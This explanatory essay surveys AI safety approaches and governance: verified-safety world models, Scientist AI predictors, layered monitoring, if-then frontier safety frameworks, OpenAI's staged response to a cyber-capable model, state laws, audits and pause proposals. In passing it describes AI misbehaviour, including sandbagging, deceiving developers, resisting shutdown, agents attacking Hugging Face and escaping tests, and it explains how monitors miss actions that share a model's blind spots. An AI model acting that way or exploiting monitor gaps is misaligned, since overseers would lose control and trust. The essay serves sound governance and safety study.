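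Writing principles requires less foresight than listing forbidden acts. A principle against helping people deceive others could cover a kind of fraud invented after the principle was written. But this relies on the model applying the principle sensibly to cases unlike those in its training, which nobody can guarantee.

Written principles for an AI system leave room for interpretation. A principle against deception, for example, might seem to forbid helping someone plan a surprise party. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says it is probably impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and compares the problem to writing a law without loopholes. More detailed principles close some gaps, but they are also more likely to conflict with each other.

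A model can also learn the wrong lesson from clear principles. Suppose the AI judge marks down every answer it recognises as harmful. The model could learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid answers that look harmful to the judge. Both lessons would earn the same scores in training, but they would lead to different behaviour when a user asked for one innocent-looking step in a dangerous plan. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation, and tests before release can easily miss it.

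### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to provide the kind of evidence that engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They doubt that testing alone can supply it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is their name for a family of methods with three parts:

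- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

Consider a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to choose its route. Suppose the world model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second and that the robot's sensors detect anyone within 10 metres. It also assumes that the robot starts braking half a second after detecting someone, and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. If the robot is travelling at *v* metres per second, it and a person walking straight towards it together cover at most

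1 + *v* + *v*²/8

metres before it stops. At 5 metres per second this comes to about 9.1 metres, which is within the range of the sensors. A speed limit of 5 metres per second therefore meets the specification. The proof holds whatever route the network chooses, as long as separate, simpler software controls the speed limit and the brakes.

Nobody has to predict the network's decisions, or even where people will walk. But if someone cycles towards the robot at 6 metres per second, the two could cover about 16 metres between them before the robot stops, and the proof no longer applies. People using this method therefore have to predict much less about the AI system but much more about its surroundings. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest software that checks during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If not, a backup system would take over and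 follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

The main objection is that nobody could build an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful might depend on the user's health and finances, and on what other people do next. The undecidability results are less of an obstacle, because a verifier only needs to prove facts about particular systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. The guarantee then accounts for possible errors in the model, but it can weaken quickly. For a system that acts once a second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 92% after a day and 50% after eight days.

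They also argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system with a harmful plan needs to predict only the parts of the world the plan relies on, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every way the system could do harm. The system's own knowledge of the world might also be spread through a network that nobody can read. Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it lets other people find mistakes in the assumptions, but they have to find them before the system does harm.

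The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has a programme based on these ideas. In 2024, it planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in real industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. *Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's director, Nora Ammann, describes how the plan had changed by May 2026. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

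The new plan, which runs until the end of 2027, starts with cybersecurity. AI agents would write software along with proofs that it is correct. A small trusted program would then check the proofs, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would still have to decide what to prove, and Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to need the most careful human review.

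This goal is more achievable than the original one, but less ambitious. Proving that a hospital's software lacks a certain kind of flaw would protect it from many attackers, human or artificial, but would not show that an AGI with access to the hospital's records was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed some narrow uses, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These uses may be the most valuable part of the approach, because their specifications are short and do not require a model of society.

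### Scientist AI

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, wants to build powerful systems that have no goals. In a 2025 paper with Cohen and others, he calls such a system a "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. It could assist scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, and help safety researchers study how to build more capable systems safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It had about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

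The argument for Scientist AI is that dangerous behaviour comes largely from how developers train agents. A system that learns by earning rewards may learn to deceive people or resist shutdown, since both can help it achieve almost any goal. A system that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design that tries to avoid both problems:

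1. Software labels the training data to separate claims from facts. If a company's website says that a drug works, the data record that the company made this claim. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people act on its answers.
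3. Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing the answer would cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if the risk is too much higher than the risk of staying silent.

To check an agent, the same code would query the predictor about the agent's next action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor's forecast with independent verification and operational controls.

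The 2026 paper's main theorem puts the probability of training a dangerous predictor at no more than *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share, before training, that dangerous predictors make up among predictors that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

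Those two figures are invented, and the case for safety depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which a predictor is very unlikely to make by chance. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem proves neither. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The labelling step still lacks a finished algorithm, so most of the progress is theoretical.

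### Whether Scientist AI would be harmless and competitive

One worry is that accuracy is itself a goal, so a system that forecasts elections could become more accurate by publishing forecasts that influence voters. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the training data are fixed, so the predictor gains nothing in training from changing the world. Users could also ask the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist. This answers the objection fairly well, as long as developers never choose new versions based on how well their published forecasts came true.

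A network may also have beliefs that do not appear in its explanations, which is harder to rule out. In the design proposed in the 2026 paper, the system must reason through explicit statements and give each one a probability, so that training penalizes inconsistent explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves the problem only partly.

People could also turn a harmless predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. A short program could do this without human help. The theorem does not cover such systems or deliberate misuse.

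Scientist AI does not remove the need for foresight either. Someone must specify which harms the guardrail checks for, and the data must contain enough information to recognise them. If the data contain no evidence of a new kind of danger, even a perfectly honest predictor could give it a low probability. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes of this kind, though a single one could be enough to cause a disaster if the question was whether a laboratory procedure might release a pathogen.

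Predictors face a commercial difficulty because companies want AI that acts. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes the companies' aim as virtual employees that can do practically any job, and a predictor alone cannot replace an employee. Bengio thinks society can get the benefits of AI without agents, for example by using a predictor to design experiments. But he acknowledges that most leading laboratories still pursue agents for the immediate profits, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

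A predictor that checks agents would not have to compete with them, and companies seem most likely to adopt the idea in this form. However, Bengio told The Guardian that such a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need to train a model on the scale of the largest companies' systems, which it cannot do with $30 million. It hopes to demonstrate the method and persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a model of that size.

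Even a successful design protects people only from the systems that use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because others could still do great damage. In January 2026 Bengio was increasingly confident that a technical solution was possible within a reasonable time. He also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. His two positions are consistent because a promising design does not restrain the agents that companies are already building.

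### Google DeepMind's layered approach

Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that any single safeguard may fail. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, and focuses on the first two. To prevent misuse, the company tests models for dangerous abilities, restricts access to those abilities and protects the trained parameters from theft.

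Google DeepMind's example of misalignment is an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people have already booked. The first layer of defence is training the system to pursue what the person actually wanted. This requires developers to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as systems surpass them. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37, even expert players did not realise how good it was. The company therefore uses AI systems to help people judge answers, for example by having systems debate one another.

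Researchers also try to keep a system's plans understandable to people. One method, MONA, trains a system to seek short-term results and uses human approval to guide its longer-term choices. A system trained this way has less reason to take a strange first step that helps only much later. But it might also miss good strategies that people do not understand, such as the one behind AlphaGo's Move 37.

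The second layer limits the damage if training has failed. A separate AI system monitors the first system's actions, and ordinary computer security restricts what the first system can access. Dragan and colleagues stress that the monitor should detect when its assessment is uncertain, then block the action or refer it for further review. This requires less foresight than a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor can stop an unfamiliar action without identifying the harm it would do.

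Layers of guardrails help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that after training, a system still attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, one task in 10,000 ends in harm. If the monitor shares the system's blind spots and misses half of the harmful actions, one task in 200 does. Two models trained on similar data by the same company could easily share blind spots, and developers may not discover this until both fail at once.

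A more sensitive monitor also gives staff more actions to review. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, staff have 1,000 to review every day. A company in a hurry could reduce that number by making the monitor less sensitive.

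## Guardrails triggered by dangerous capabilities

Monitoring everything an AI system does is expensive, and many systems are too weak to need it. A company or government can instead write a strict rule now that takes effect only if a system shows a particular dangerous ability. The safeguards become compulsory whenever that ability appears, so nobody has to forecast a date. If it never appears, the rule costs little beyond the testing. People who doubt that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can accept such a rule because they expect never to pay for the safeguards.

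### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He judged that the best models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if the safeguards are not ready.

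A complete commitment therefore has four parts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies them to biological and chemical weapons roughly as follows:

1. The company names a capability. Here, the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
2. It chooses a test. Experts write questions about each stage of making a biological weapon, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. The company puts them to a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals.
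3. It specifies safeguards, such as refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring of users and protection of the trained parameters against theft.
4. It says what happens if the safeguards are missing. In this case, OpenAI does not release the model.

Without the fourth part, the company has promised only to work on safeguards. The first part can also be weaker than it looks. No number defines "meaningful" help, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that the model has reached the threshold.

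### What the leading developers promise

Companies publish their if-then commitments in documents known as frontier safety frameworks. The table compares three of them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Thresholds such as AI that fits two years of progress into one | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels", including for manipulation and AI research |
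| Test | The company's own evaluations, which it describes in risk reports | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |
| Safeguard | Measures set out in the risk reports | Protection before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A reviewed argument that the risk is manageable |
| If it is missing | No firm promise to pause | No release at High; at Critical, a halt to development until standards exist | No launch until the review is complete |

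Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause. In August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) summarises Google DeepMind's framework, which requires a review before an external launch. Models that could greatly speed up AI research also need a review before large-scale use inside the company, because they could do damage without being released. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. The summary gives no point at which the company would stop developing a model.

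OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about stopping. It covers only abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and only if the company can describe how the harm would happen and measure the ability behind it. Some worrying abilities don't meet these criteria, including "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in an evaluation than in use. OpenAI studies these separately and has not set thresholds for them.

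A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's top executives can reject its advice, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

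OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, complained that the document was not much of a commitment because it didn't require a specific level of assurance. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

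### How OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without step-by-step human help, it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not know about, in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if, again without such help, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

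On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The framework requires a halt only once a model has reached Critical, so it did not yet require one for Astra. It also required OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and to add protections during development if OpenAI forecast that a model would become Critical. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

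Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no role. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring system, automated detectors examined all the text a model generated and passed suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it covered, so a developer could save a lot of money by skipping it.

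On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also used flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. Those safeguards must limit the risk during development as well as after release.

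OpenAI had already introduced new requirements and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before the announcement, so the formal finding stopped very little work. The slowdown came earlier, when OpenAI was still uncertain, and went further than the framework required at that stage. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in mid-August it was still planning the revision, and in its September announcement it judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

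OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September. By then, the framework required safeguards good enough for people outside the company to use the model. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to give more defenders access later. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

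These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the forbidden requests still got past the model's own refusals, and other safeguards had to catch them. The framework sets no acceptable failure rate, so an outsider cannot work out whether Astra passed. OpenAI named the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company has since held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

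### What the law requires

Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill selected models by cost and size, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

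The table shows the main laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the largest models, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
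| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
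| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits | Independent auditors | Takes effect in early 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the New York law and compares it with the other two state laws. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives the start date for the Illinois audits.

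Two other Californian bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Tam's November 2026 overview lists neither among the state laws on advanced AI.

The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in California or New York. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of about $600 million in the EU, compared with $3 million, or 0.015% of its revenue, for a later violation in New York. In the United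 States, bad publicity and lawsuits may worry such a company more than fines do.

These state laws make large developers publish a framework but mostly let them choose its thresholds and safeguards. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Compulsory transparency also lets regulators penalise companies for breaking promises they could otherwise ignore, but that gives companies a reason to promise less.

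Incident reporting has a similar weakness, because a regulator learns only about incidents that fit the legal definition. California's definition of a critical incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The definition may not cover a model that escapes a test and reads a stranger's files without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer in this way.

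In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it was being singled out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

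The attorney general is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The attorney general also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

Congress could still replace much of the state legislation. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding to AI developers' duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A revised version would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little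 human involvement.

Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a debate in which a technology industry representative repeated the complaint that state rules are inconsistent. Part of this problem already has a solution, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois let a developer meet some duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

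### Why lawmakers count computation

A law needs a simple way to decide which models it covers. The EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of word-sized pieces of text, called tokens, that the model trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

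Developers can calculate this number before training starts, and it does not depend on how well anyone tests the finished model. It is therefore useful for deciding who has to run tests, but much less useful for deciding which models are dangerous, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below both thresholds.

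Developers can also improve a model without adding much to its training computation, by training it on a larger model's answers or letting it use more computation when it answers a question. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models. It can also end up covering harmless ones, because ordinary commercial models will pass it as chips become cheaper.

The EU lets the Commission change the threshold and designate smaller models that pose similar risks. California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions each year. These corrections are sensible, but they require officials to work out which small models are dangerous, and the threshold was meant to make that unnecessary.

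In late 2026, OpenAI proposed basing safety limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. The proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), would require companies to prove that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed limit. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models did.

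Perplexity captures improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Like the loss, it does not reliably predict any particular skill. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Checks by outsiders

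The strictest kind of check is licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a model until a regulator finds it safe, as with a new medicine. A trigger, by contrast, lets work continue unless tests find danger. Neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor the three state laws require a licence. Some bipartisan proposals in Congress come closer, with government evaluations before release and powers to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

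With audits, the company still makes the decision, but an outsider examines it. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. If the framework is weak, the developer could pass every year while running serious risks. Audits are still worth having, because without them the public has only the company's word that it ran the tests.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can notice problems that never reach a formal report. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, the company signed agreements with four research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their work:

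- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio website, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

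Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it a team of six for four months and the right to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a reasonable protection against suppression, though readers may learn only that something is missing.

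Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims could form part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Critics can see which claims support the conclusion and challenge them, which is harder to do with a list of test scores. If Apollo found that models could hide their reasoning, for example, the absence of known attempts would be much less reassuring.

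OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers do not yet understand well. They have no evidence about the next model comparable to the decades of evidence aircraft engineers have about how metal fails.

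OpenAI says its embedded evaluators help it meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. Signing may still make it harder for a company to refuse outside scrutiny altogether.

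### Whether anyone would notice in time

A trigger works only if someone detects the ability before it causes harm. Tests can miss abilities, for the reasons given earlier, so OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what a model can do. One remedy is to act when tests cannot rule out danger, rather than wait for them to confirm it. OpenAI did this with Astra, imposing its first restrictions 25 days before it confirmed the Critical level. This approach causes more false alarms, which a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to avoid.

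Another remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous when a model's time horizon reaches *H*. If developers test every *t* days, need *s* days to build safeguards, and see the horizon double every *d* days, the trigger should be no higher than

*H* / 2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*).

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests happen every 60 days, and safeguards take 180 days to put in place. The trigger should then be at about 11 hours if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 6 hours if it doubles every 89 days. So even a rule that sets no date depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve between one test and the next. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a margin based on past progress could be too small.

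Developers also have to identify the right danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so its strictest rule did not apply to them. The damage came more from what the agents tried to do and from weak isolation than from a model crossing the top threshold. OpenAI's monitoring also did not cover every test that gave models access to tools. Commitments tied to capabilities therefore need to be backed by basic security for all advanced models, whatever their test scores.

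Even when everyone can see that a trigger has been met, developers may not act. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made those promises, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of the warning signs are less dangerous than they seemed. But a developer can claim this each time a model reaches a threshold, so a promise is more reliable if someone else decides whether to change it.

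## Proposals to pause, ban or internationally limit AGI

A rule triggered by a dangerous capability lets developers keep building until a test detects that capability. Some people doubt that testers would detect it in time or that companies would keep their promises. They argue that nobody should build AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, until researchers know how to control it. Others would let companies continue at a slower pace.

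### The argument for not building it yet

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), makes a broad case against AGI in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. Engineers who design a better aeroplane learn more about how aeroplanes work, but developers can make an AI system more capable without understanding it any better, because they train it instead of designing it. They can train it to give acceptable answers, but Aguirre says nobody has even a theoretical method for making it reliably value what people value. Like Bengio, he expects capable agents to resist shutdown whatever their goals. He also expects them to seek power, much as companies that pursue only profit end up seeking political influence.

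*The Problem*, an essay calling for an aggressive policy response, argues that progress will not stop at human level. If systems with human-level generality quickly lead to superintelligence, people may not get to practise on AGI before they have to deal with it.

Unpredictability alone does not justify a ban, since people use many things whose behaviour they cannot predict in detail. The case for a ban also depends on failure being irreversible, which Aguirre argues at length, and on delay being useful. If ten more years of research would leave people no better at controlling AI, a pause would only postpone the problem. Supporters can point to projects such as Bengio's Scientist AI, which might mature in that time, but nobody knows how long they need.

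### Pauses and bans

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the letter was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his argument that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, researchers would have learned little about alignment during the proposed pause.

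FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions avoid the need to choose an end date in advance. However, the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how many dissenters a consensus can include, or which systems are close enough to superintelligence for the prohibition to cover them.

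In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists among its references.

Aguirre draws a more precise line, defining AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with only one or two of these are much safer. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in one area but takes no actions of its own, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, and would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and systems that run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Autonomy is the weak point of this definition, because a short program can turn a capable chatbot into an agent, just as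 it could with Scientist AI. The limits on computation would therefore have to cover systems that the definition misses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

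The two limits differ by a factor of a thousand because they reflect different views of what is already dangerous. Aguirre's limit would let companies keep improving models for some time. MIRI's draft treats even training a new GPT-4 as too risky, since better methods might produce far more capable models with the same computation.

### Slowing down

More people want the means to slow AI development than want a ban. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

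Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it permanently.
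2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

A company can take the first step alone. Amodei expects the second to need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that every developer pause certain work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Antitrust law is an obstacle to that scheme too.

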